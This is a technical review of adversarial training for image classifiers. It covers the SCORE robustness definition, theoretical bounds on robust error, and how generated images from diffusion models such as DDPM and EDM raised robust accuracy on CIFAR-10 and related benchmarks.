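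For small attack limits ε, Pang and colleagues show that SCORE is approximately the ordinary error plus 2ε times the difference between two gradients. This result holds under some assumptions and uses the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. The gradients measure how fast the true and predicted probabilities of the most likely class change with the image. A network with a low SCORE therefore has to match the slope of the true probabilities as well as their values. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the gradients of robust networks tend to highlight recognizable shapes.

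They tested both errors on a one-dimensional problem with known probabilities and 60,000 training points. The network trained on the usual error did not learn the true probabilities, while the one trained on SCORE came close. In a second test with six points, training on SCORE recovered more of the true pattern than ordinary training did.

### Bounds on SCORE and an account of overfitting

Real datasets don't include true probabilities. To attack a network under SCORE, a developer would have to know how these probabilities change as the image's pixels change. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the changes with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy to use in training. So they looked for a link between SCORE and the usual error.

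Their first theorem replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both errors with a true distance D, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(x),\, p(x')\big)\Big].$$

The constant C measures how much the true probabilities change across the inputs the attacker can reach. It doesn't depend on the network, and nobody can compute it exactly for real images. The proof bounds the distance between p(x′) and q(x′) by applying the triangle inequality with p(x) as the intermediate point.

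Pang and colleagues use the upper bound to justify minimizing the usual error instead of SCORE. But the bound is lowest for whichever network has the lowest usual error, so minimizing it can select the wrong one. With the ℓ1 distance, C is 0.8 in the three-point example. The constant prediction has a usual error of 0.53, so its SCORE is at most 1.33. The true probabilities have a usual error of 0.8 and a bound of 1.6, although their SCORE is zero. A developer who minimized the bound would end up with the constant prediction.

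Pang and colleagues use the lower bound to explain robust overfitting. SCORE can be zero only if the usual error equals C. Once training pushes the usual error below C, SCORE must be at least the difference, which grows as training continues. In a one-dimensional test with C ≈ 0.12, SCORE fell for about the first 100 training steps, then began to rise as the usual error dropped below C. Pang and colleagues derive a similar result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and conclude that training should stop before the usual error becomes too small.

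This explanation resembles the label-noise account of overfitting, since in both the problem is giving one fixed target to every altered version of an image. But it does not match the measurements well. The theorem is about averages over all possible images and implies that robust overfitting would remain with unlimited data, yet extra images largely eliminated it in experiments by Rice and colleagues. Robust overfitting also appears in the usual measure on test images, whereas the theorem describes a network that keeps improving on that measure while its SCORE gets worse. Pang and colleagues say their explanation is not conclusive.

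### Squared error in place of divergence

True distances did poorly as training losses. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with the ℓ1 distance reached at most 47.76% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 53.02% for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A second theorem extends the analysis to increasing convex functions of a distance, which includes the squared error

$$\|p - q\|_2^2 = \sum_y \big(p_y - q_y\big)^2.$$

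The squared error reached 54.63%, the best result of the eight losses tested. A third theorem shows that with any true distance and β of at least 1, the TRADES loss lies between the usual error and 1 + 2β times that error. Pang and colleagues therefore applied the same change to TRADES.

The final method is therefore ordinary PGD-AT or TRADES with a different formula for comparing probabilities. It does not minimize SCORE, because the prediction at x′ still has the label of x as its target. In the three-point example, the constant still has the lower squared error, 0.21 versus 0.32. The theorems also do not explain why squared error should work better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because Pang and colleagues derive the same kind of bound for both.

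A simpler explanation is that squared error gives less weight than cross-entropy does to images the network gets badly wrong. With two classes, let q be the probability of the correct class. The slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − q for cross-entropy and 4q(1 − q)² for squared error. At q = 0.5, both are 0.5. At q = 0.01, the slope is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only 0.04 for squared error, so such an image barely affects the update. This would fit evidence that hard or ambiguous images contribute to robust overfitting, and it doesn't depend on a new definition of robustness. No experiment in the paper separates the two explanations.

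### Results with and without generated images

The first comparison used a ResNet-18 trained without additional data, using settings from *Bag of Tricks*. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. Clipping limits how much the loss on any one image can affect training.

| Method | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | KL divergence | 82.46 | 48.39 |
| PGD-AT | Squared error | 82.13 | 49.41 |
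| PGD-AT | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 | 49.63 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 | 49.14 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 | 49.44 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 | 49.57 |

Squared error improved PGD-AT's accuracy mainly under attack, by 1.0 points, and TRADES's mainly on clean images, by 2.0 points. Both gains are several times the variation between runs, unlike TRADES's 0.3-point gain under attack. The improvement held up under AutoAttack from the start, unlike those from the MMC loss and hypersphere embedding. To check further for masked gradients, Pang and colleagues raised the attack limit on two larger networks, and the networks' accuracy fell to zero, as expected if gradients are not masked.

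The larger experiments followed a training setup published in 2021 by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind, which used TRADES and a million images generated by DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model. Pang and colleagues changed the loss to squared error, lowered β to 3 or 4, halved the batch size, and trained for 400 epochs instead of 800. All figures are for the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
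|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 85.97 | 60.73 |
| | Squared error, β = 3 | 88.61 | 61.04 |
| | Squared error, β = 4 | 88.10 | 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 86.94 | 63.58 |
| | Squared error, β = 3 | 89.01 | 63.35 |
| | Squared error, β = 4 | 88.57 | 63.74 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 60.46 | 33.49 |
| | Squared error, β = 3 | 65.56 | 33.05 |
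| | Squared error, β = 4 | 63.99 | 33.65 |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points, while robust accuracy rose or fell by less than a point. With an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, both improved. For β = 4, clean accuracy rose from 90.24% to 90.83%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 77.37% to 78.10%. These networks ranked near the top of RobustBench, but below a WRN-70-16 that another DeepMind team had trained with 100 million generated images. That WRN-70-16 scored 66.10% under AutoAttack and 88.74% on clean images.

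Much of the clean gain probably came from the smaller β. With squared error fixed, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, while its AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 60.78% to 60.89%. At β = 6, clean accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than that of the network by Rebuffi and colleagues. A comparison with the original loss at a smaller β is missing. It would need care because the two losses have different scales, so the same β weights the penalty differently in each.

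Pang and colleagues contrast the small effect of β on robust accuracy with the original TRADES experiments, where a smaller β clearly lowered robust accuracy. Those experiments used a small network and no generated images, which suggests that some of the trade-off comes from having too few images, or too small a network, rather than from the loss.

### Whether the definition is to blame

Benchmarks count right and wrong answers rather than measure differences in probability. A version of SCORE that did the same would count an error when the network's answer at x′ differs from the most likely true label at x′. Pang and colleagues assume, as most researchers in the field do, that this label is the same everywhere in B(x). Under this assumption, SCORE gives the same robust accuracy as the usual definition, and they use the standard tests unmodified. The new definition therefore changes only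 the training objective.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) had already argued, in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, that the trade-off results from a careless definition of robust error. They count a change to an input as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the same answer before and after it, while the tested classifier is right before and wrong after. They prove that if the reference is also the most accurate classifier possible, minimizing a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error produces a classifier that is just as accurate. The trade-off returns if the reference is less accurate. The 2022 paper does not cite this work.

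Suggala and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, the old definition leads to classifiers with the best possible clean accuracy if the best classifier's answer never changes within the attacker's limit of any real input. The proof assumes unlimited data, no restriction on the kind of classifier, and label probabilities that are never close to 50%. The predicted probabilities may be too close to 50%, but they stay on the correct side of it.

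This is a serious problem for the argument that the definition causes the trade-off. The condition is essentially the same assumption that lets Pang and colleagues keep the usual test. If it holds, the old loss need not reduce accuracy with unlimited data, at least with two classes. If it fails, as in the examples by Tsipras and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, SCORE removes the conflict by accepting a new label for the altered input, but it then no longer measures the same thing as the leaderboard.

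The old loss could still do harm in practice, where networks and datasets are limited, because a network that uses its capacity to keep probabilities flat may make more mistakes near the boundary between classes. This is a weaker claim than the paper's main one, and testing it would require a practical way to minimize SCORE itself.

Pang and colleagues also accept that a shortage of training data can produce a trade-off under SCORE. They argue that a network trained on SCORE will approach the true probabilities as the data grow. This argument does not cover the squared-error method, which keeps the old target. A later paper, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), also emphasizes the amount of training data and argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize.

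### Limits from uncertain labels

Even with unlimited data, some images may not have a single correct label. A blurry picture could show a cat or the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on such data. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use it to derive an upper limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack.

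They argue that a robust classifier has to extend each image's label to all the images around it, which is like blurring the data distribution. Where classes are close together, the blurred labels overlap. They prove that blurring cannot reduce the Bayes error. The Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% in a two-dimensional example with two crescent-shaped classes, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another synthetic dataset.

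For CIFAR-10, they estimate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, compared with the usual 8/255. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023. Their estimate depends on giving the neighbors of x the same label as x, which Pang and colleagues criticize.

The estimate is probably too low. A higher attack limit can only reduce true robust accuracy, so the ceiling at 8/255 should be lower still. Yet Wang and colleagues reported more than 70% under AutoAttack at that limit in 2023. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound, so this result does not strictly disprove the ceiling, but for the ceiling to hold, the attack would have to miss many vulnerable images. The error more likely comes from the estimate of the data distribution. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each known image and adds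 the clouds together. This method is unreliable when each image has thousands of color values. If the classes are as far apart as the images that Yang and colleagues measured, blurring by 2/255 would create no overlap.

In reply to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun argue that photographs always lose information, so some labels must be uncertain. They cite CIFAR-10H, in which several people labeled each image and did not all agree on more than a third of the images. Under Zhang and Sun's strictest definition, a classifier cannot be robust on any image with an uncertain label. Taken literally, that would limit accuracy to about two thirds even without an attack, although ordinary networks match the recorded labels on more than 90% of test images. Zhang and Sun therefore calculate a separate ceiling for the usual test, the 67.49% figure. Disagreement among people is good evidence that the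 Bayes error is above zero, but it does not show how much this lowers robust accuracy.

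## Why generated images can help when the training set is fixed

The million generated images in the group's 2022 experiments came from DeepMind, whose researchers first posted the method in March 2021. A Princeton team independently posted a similar one the next month. Both teams started from a theory that robust networks need far more training data than ordinary ones.

### How many samples robust learning needs

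Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial dataset simple enough for exact proofs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d coordinates:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \|\theta\| = \sqrt{d}.$$

Each class is a round cloud centered on θ or −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and σ, which grows in proportion to d^(1/4), sets how much the clouds overlap. The learner estimates θ with ŵ, the average of y_i x_i over n samples, and classifies a new input by the sign of ŵ·x.

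One sample can be enough for high accuracy on clean inputs. The estimate is very noisy, but thousands of weak hints add up while most of the noise cancels. An attacker prevents this cancellation by moving every coordinate against the sign of the estimate, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values in ŵ. Noise makes that sum larger, so a poor estimate gives the attacker more power. More samples reduce the noise, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number required for robust accuracy satisfies

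$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

once ε is large enough for one sample not to suffice. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, so √d is about 55. The theorem doesn't specify the constants c and c′, so a direct calculation shows the scale better. With σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, a classifier built from one sample is right on about 99.9% of clean inputs but only about 2% of attacked ones. With ten samples, it is right on about 99.8% of attacked inputs.

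These numbers do not apply to photographs. The class centers in the model are about 2 apart in every coordinate, whereas no color value in an image can change by more than 1, so putting 8/255 into the formula makes no sense. The gap also depends on the kind of data. It disappears in a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, if each altered value is rounded back to +1 or −1. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

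Their suggestion that CIFAR-10 is too small is based on an experiment in which a Wide ResNet correctly classified nearly every attacked training image but only 47% of attacked test images.

### Photographs from outside the benchmark

The obvious remedy was to collect more images, and their labels turned out to matter less. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under attack. Like the TRADES penalty, the stability part requires no labels.

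Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a practical method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label new photographs, and then ran TRADES on the old and new images together. In the Gaussian model, they proved that learning from guessed labels needs only a constant factor more inputs than learning from true ones. If a third of the guessed labels are wrong, they cancel an equal number of right ones and leave a third of the signal, so the average still points toward θ as the noise shrinks.

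The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh for everything else, took the 50,000 best matches for each class, and left out any image close to the CIFAR-10 test set. Under their strongest PGD attack, a WRN-28-10 trained with these images kept 62.5% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. Under AutoAttack, the figures are 59.53% and 53.08%. Adding only a fifth of the images gave roughly half the gain.

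SVHN's extra images come with true labels, so training on those labels can be compared with training on guessed ones. At ε = 4/255, accuracy under PGD attack was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true ones. A parallel study, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), also found that unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labeled ones.

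*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. Tiny Images also posed a practical problem, because its creators withdrew it for containing offensive pictures.

### A generator adds no information

Generated images avoid the need for a second collection, but their benefit is puzzling. A generator trained only on the 50,000 training images cannot provide information about the true distribution beyond what those images contain. The lower limit proved by Schmidt and colleagues applies here too, since it covers any procedure that turns n samples into a classifier, including one that trains a generator first. In their Gaussian model, a developer could fit a Gaussian to each class and draw a million new points from it, but the average of those points would be almost exactly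 the developer's original estimate of the class mean.

If generated images help on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training must have been making poor use of the real ones. This is plausible because training accuracy is much higher than test accuracy. The training images constrain the classifier's behavior near them but much less elsewhere.

A generator's design determines how it fills the gaps between training images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, then applies this to patterns of noise it has never seen. If its built-in assumptions suit photographs, it produces plausible new images, and the classifier then has to be stable under small changes to these images as well. The added knowledge comes from the choice of generator rather than from new observations, and a badly chosen generator could do harm.

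### The DeepMind experiments

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the method. They later split the paper in two, and the part on generated images became *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). The method has three steps:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images.
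2. Generate 100,000 images per class, using the classifier to label them if the generator doesn't.
3. Train a robust network on both sets of images.

With f_N for the ordinary classifier and D̂ for the generated images, the last step minimizes

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{train}} \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat D} \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), f_N(x)\big).$$

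In practice they used the TRADES loss. The weight α is the share of real images in each batch, so at α = 0.3 a batch has seven generated images for every three real ones.

The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under attacks from AutoAttack combined with a similar attack from DeepMind. CutMix is an ordinary augmentation method that replaces part of one training image with part of another.

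| Added to the training set | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.44 | 57.17 |
| CutMix | 57.50 | 60.07 |
| 1 million DDPM images | 60.73 | 63.58 |
| 1 million DDPM images and CutMix | 60.73 | 64.20 |
| 500,000 external photographs | 63.05 | 65.88 |
| 100 million DDPM images, longer training | 63.38 | 66.10 |

A million generated images gave nearly three quarters of the gain from half a million real photographs. In the first version of the paper, the networks trained with and without generated images received the same number of updates, about 39,000, so extra updates cannot explain the gain. However, the batches with generated images were twice as large.

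About half of the smaller network's gain was available without a generator. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, the other half of the split paper, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) report that CutMix works well with weight averaging, although earlier studies had found such augmentation useless in adversarial training. Both CutMix and DDPM images stop robust overfitting, so the averaged weights keep improving until the end of training. On the smaller network, adding CutMix to the generated images did not improve robust accuracy, which suggests that the two methods largely solve the same problem.

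The last row of the table is harder to interpret because Gowal and colleagues raised the number of images to 100 million and also trained for 2,000 epochs, several times longer than before, so the separate effects are unknown. The WRN-70-16 scored 66.11% under AutoAttack alone. Square Attack found no further errors, so there was no sign of gradient masking. A network of the same size trained on external photographs with CutMix did slightly better, at 66.58%, and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Generating the images is also slow. The Princeton team needed 23.8 hours on four graphics cards for a million DDPM images, and at that speed 100 million would take more than three months.

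The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer training images. With five million generated images and ε = 4/255, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 44.44% to 45.30% for a ResNet-152 and from 42.57% to 42.75% for a ResNet-50. The smaller gain is consistent with generated images helping on CIFAR-10 by making up for a shortage of data, although ImageNet's larger images are also harder to generate well.

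### Coverage and realism

Even very unrealistic images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the training images of each class and sampled from it, which produced colored blurs. Training on a mixture of 80% real images and 20% blurs raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.93 points. This gain is probably not noise, because ten baseline runs varied by only 0.39 points and every mixture with 50% to 90% real images did better than real images alone.

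They explain this result with a theorem about a network of unlimited capacity. Training on generated data gives the best possible robust network under three conditions:

- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator never produces an altered version of a realistic image that fools this classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing images arbitrarily close to every realistic one.

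The reasoning is that the generated data includes the real images, so a network that makes no errors on the generated data makes none on the real images either. A network with unlimited capacity can also fit the rest of the generated data, even if it is meaningless. If capacity is limited, unrealistic images use up part of it, so the generated distribution has to match the real one.

The first condition assumes a perfect ordinary classifier, so the theorem doesn't cover learning the correct labels. That fits the earlier work on unlabeled photographs. Fifty thousand images are enough to train an ordinary classifier to about 96% clean accuracy, and the robust network mainly needs more images on which to learn to keep giving those answers when the images are slightly perturbed.

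To test coverage, Gowal and colleagues treated images from BigGAN, an older generator, as the real distribution. They trained on 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images, and increased the number of classes in that 1% from zero to ten. Larger networks benefited much more than smaller ones, and with all ten classes the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of the ResNet-18. Coverage can therefore make up for poor realism, but only if the network has enough capacity.

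They also compared five generators on CIFAR-10. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network computes from generated and real images, with lower values being better. To measure coverage, they took 10,000 images from each generator, found the closest test image to each, and counted the distinct test images this produced. The robust accuracy figures are for a WRN-28-10, which reaches 54.44% without generated images.

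| Generator | FID | Test images reached | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.10% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has the better FID, but DDPM has slightly better coverage, and training on its images gave a more robust network. This suggests that coverage matters, but DDPM covered only 0.8 points more of the test images, which hardly accounts for a 2.6-point difference in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also describe the distance used to measure coverage as inaccurate.

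### When robustness transfers

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, the Princeton study, asked when a network that is robust on generated images will also be robust on real ones. They define the robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h misclassifies. For real data D and generated data D̃ with equal class proportions, they prove that

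$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\big| \;\le\; W(D, \tilde D).$$

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between real and generated images when they are paired within each class to make that average as small as possible. The proof uses this pairing. If a generated image is 3 away from its paired real image and 5 away from the nearest error, then that error is at most 8 away from the real image. Averaging over all pairs gives the inequality in one direction, and swapping the real and generated images gives it in the other.

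The theorem is informative only if W is small compared with the robustness itself. W is hard to estimate from samples of real images, so Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute called ARC. They trained a network to distinguish generated images from real ones while an attacker altered both, and measured the network's accuracy at increasing attack limits. ARC is the area between that accuracy curve and 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. It is small if slight changes make the two kinds of image indistinguishable. They prove only that W is at least four times ARC, so ARC can show that the distributions are far apart but not that they are close.

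ARC correctly ranked seven generators by how well their images train a robust classifier. For each generator, a ResNet-18 was trained on a million generated images, without any real ones, and tested on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy ranged from 53.1% for DDPM and 45.0% for StyleGAN down to 32.4%, whereas FID ranked StyleGAN first. The same network reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images, so the million DDPM images alone produced a more robust classifier than the real ones did.

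A ResNet-18 could distinguish unperturbed DDPM images from real ones with 98.3% accuracy, so the generated images have detectable flaws. Tiny adversarial perturbations hide these flaws, and adversarial training applies larger perturbations to every image, which may be why the flaws do little harm.

Labels might explain part of the ranking. Three of the generators, including DDPM, produce unlabeled images, which Sehwag and colleagues labeled with a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10. The other four produce images of a requested class, and some images may not match the request. In ordinary training, all three classifier-labeled sets led to higher clean accuracy than any of the other four. But ARC does not use class labels, so its success suggests that the images themselves matter too.

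Sehwag and colleagues raised a WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 60.6% by mixing ten million DDPM images with the real training images. Using StyleGAN images instead gave 52.5%, slightly below the original 53.1%. StyleGAN2 images had raised accuracy by 3.7 points in the DeepMind experiments, perhaps because Gowal and colleagues tuned the proportion of real images for each generator.

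The Princeton team also measured certified accuracy, which does not depend on any attack. At ε = 2/255, a network trained with generated images reached 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for Carmon and colleagues' network, which was trained with external photographs. Weaknesses in the attacks used for testing therefore can't fully explain the benefit.

### Copied images and wrong labels

A generator might reproduce some of its training images. These copies would waste computing time, but they could not explain the gain, because they add nothing that the training set lacks. DDPM's images also made a better training set than the originals, which would have been impossible if they were all copies.

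Gowal and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing generated images with 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and each other. If a generator only copied, and the comparison included the images it copied, all the nearest neighbors would be training images. For DDPM, 29.29% of the nearest neighbors were training images and 29.17% were test images. With a different similarity measure, the shares were 31.20% and 26.39%, which suggests that DDPM images are somewhat closer to the training set. The comparison included only a fifth of the training images, so it could miss a small share of exact copies.

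Wrong labels reduce the benefit, but not by much. The classifier that labeled the DDPM images was 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. When Gowal and colleagues replaced it with one that was only 74.47% accurate, robust accuracy fell from 60.73% to 58.15% for the WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 59.83% for the WRN-70-16. Even with these poor labels, both networks were more robust than when trained without generated images. If the loss is roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels, the better classifier's errors lowered robust accuracy by about half a percentage point for the smaller network and by less than one point for the larger.

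## The 2023 records with images from a better diffusion model

By 2022, newer diffusion models made more realistic images than DDPM in far fewer steps. Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM's images with those from one of these models, the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which Tero Karras and colleagues had introduced that year. They kept the DeepMind training setup almost unchanged, and their networks set records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also ran many experiments that each varied one part of the method, so readers can estimate how much of the gain came from the images and how much from longer training and larger networks.

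### Making and choosing the images

EDM's denoiser D(x; σ) estimates the clean image behind a picture x with noise of strength σ. To make a new image, EDM starts from pure noise and lowers σ to zero while following the equation

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D(x;\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

Lowering σ from 10 to 8, for example, moves the picture a fifth of the way toward the denoiser's current estimate. The estimate changes along the way, so large straight steps stray from the curved path the picture should follow. EDM takes a trial step, recomputes the direction at its end, and then takes the real step along the average of the two directions. This doubles the computation per step but follows the curve so closely that about 20 steps are enough.

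DDPM's images had needed labels from a separate classifier. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional version of EDM, which generates images of a requested class, so the requested class serves as the label. For CIFAR-10, this generator was trained only on the benchmark's training images.

For experiments with one million images, the researchers generated 500,000 per class, scored them with an ordinary WRN-28-10 that is 96.15% accurate on clean test images, and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class. For larger sets, they kept every image.

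The filtering seems to have made little difference. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) used the same training procedure with a million images chosen at random from a set that Wang and colleagues had released. Their WRN-28-10 scored 63.13% under AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 63.35% for the filtered million. At the ℓ2 limit of 128/255, the random images did better, at 80.79% compared with 79.98%. One possible reason is that the filter removes images near class boundaries, and those images may be useful for robustness.

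### The training recipe

Each batch mixes real and generated images. Real images make up 30% of the batch when the generated set has one million images, and usually 20% when the set is larger. An epoch is always 50,000 images, regardless of the size of the generated set, so at 30% it contains 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones.

Wang and colleagues train with the TRADES loss at β = 5, label smoothing of 0.1, and a ten-step PGD attack. The weight decay is 0.0005, as *Bag of Tricks* recommends. They average the weights with τ = 0.995, which covers roughly the last 200 updates. The learning rate peaks at 0.2 and declines along a cosine curve. To choose the best epoch, they measure accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 training images set aside for validation.

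### The records

For all three records, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack in percent, except in the last column.

| Dataset and limit | Earlier best, no external data | Earlier best, external data | New record | Clean accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.11 | 66.58 | 70.69 | 93.25 |
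| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 80.42 | 82.32 | 84.86 | 95.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.64 | 36.88 | 42.67 | 75.22 |

The new networks beat even those trained with external photographs. Compared with the earlier best without external data, clean accuracy at the ℓ∞ limit rose by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11.7 points on CIFAR-100. A WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs reached 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, beating the earlier record of 66.11% set by a network with seven times as many weights.

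Generated images also removed much of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The ordinary WRN-28-10 that scored the images has a clean accuracy of 96.15%. A robust network of the same design reached 84.55% without generated images, 91.12% with a million, and 92.44% after the longest training. The gap shrank from 11.6 points to 3.7 with essentially the same loss function, so the usual definition of robust error did not make most of the original gap unavoidable.

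The improvement on SVHN was smaller. A WRN-28-10 reached 61.85% with a million images, compared with 61.09% for the best DDPM result. It reached 64.01% with 50 million images and longer training.

TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, all taken from ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM on those images alone, a million generated images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With an EDM model trained on all of ImageNet, they got 31.30%. Gowal and colleagues had reached 26.66% with an older diffusion model also trained on ImageNet. Both ImageNet models were trained on more than a million photographs outside the TinyImageNet training set, so the higher scores depend on external data. The share of real images in each batch also differed, but the gain of 9.7 points with external data, compared with 1.8 without it, suggests that a generator can help much more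 when it is trained on additional photographs.

### Where the CIFAR-10 gain came from

The next table shows the four steps from a small network trained without generated images to the record. All scores are for the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | AutoAttack (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 512 | 400 | 54.37 | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 63.35 | 8.98 |
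| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 512 | 400 | 64.53 | 1.18 |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 67.17 | 2.64 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 70.69 | 3.52 |

The first million images account for 55% of the total 16.3-point gain. Another 49 million add little unless the developer also trains for longer. The last two steps, which mainly require more computing power, add 6.2 points.

Random variation between runs is small compared with these gains. Wang and colleagues trained the network in the second row five times and got 63.35 ± 0.12% under AutoAttack and 91.12 ± 0.15% on clean images. A difference of less than about 0.3 points between two single runs therefore means little. They lacked the resources to repeat every experiment.

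Several of these steps change more than one factor at a time. The set of 50 million images is unfiltered, unlike the set of one million. The third step changes both batch size and epochs but keeps the number of weight updates at about 40,000, so the gain comes from using four times as many images per update. The last step enlarges the network and also raises the number of updates to about 98,000.

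The gain from each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made. With one million images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs, switching from the WRN-28-10 to the WRN-70-16 raised accuracy from 63.35% to 65.54%, a gain of 2.2 points instead of 3.5. Longer training helps only when there are generated images, so the 2.6-point gain can't be credited to longer training alone. Without generated images, doubling the epochs from 400 to 800 lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%.

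The gain from the first million images also depends on the baseline. The 54.37% comes from the best epoch, epoch 91. By epoch 400 the network had fallen to 45.29%, and measured from there the first million images would add 18.2 points. But in the DeepMind experiments, the same architecture reached 57.50% without a generator, using CutMix and weight averaging. Compared with that, the first million images add about 5.9 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the generator contributes.

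### DDPM and EDM at equal budgets

Some of the earlier networks trained with DDPM images had the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs as networks trained with EDM images. The table compares their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets. The DDPM results in the first two rows come from Pang and colleagues, the third from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the last from Gowal and colleagues.

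| Network | Generated images | Epochs | DDPM | EDM | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 61.51 (88.10) | 63.35 (91.12) | 1.8 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 63.74 (88.57) | 65.54 (91.98) | 1.8 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 60.73 (87.33) | 63.96 (91.43) | 3.2 |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million (DDPM), 50 million (EDM) | 2,000 | 66.11 (88.74) | 70.69 (93.25) | 4.6 |

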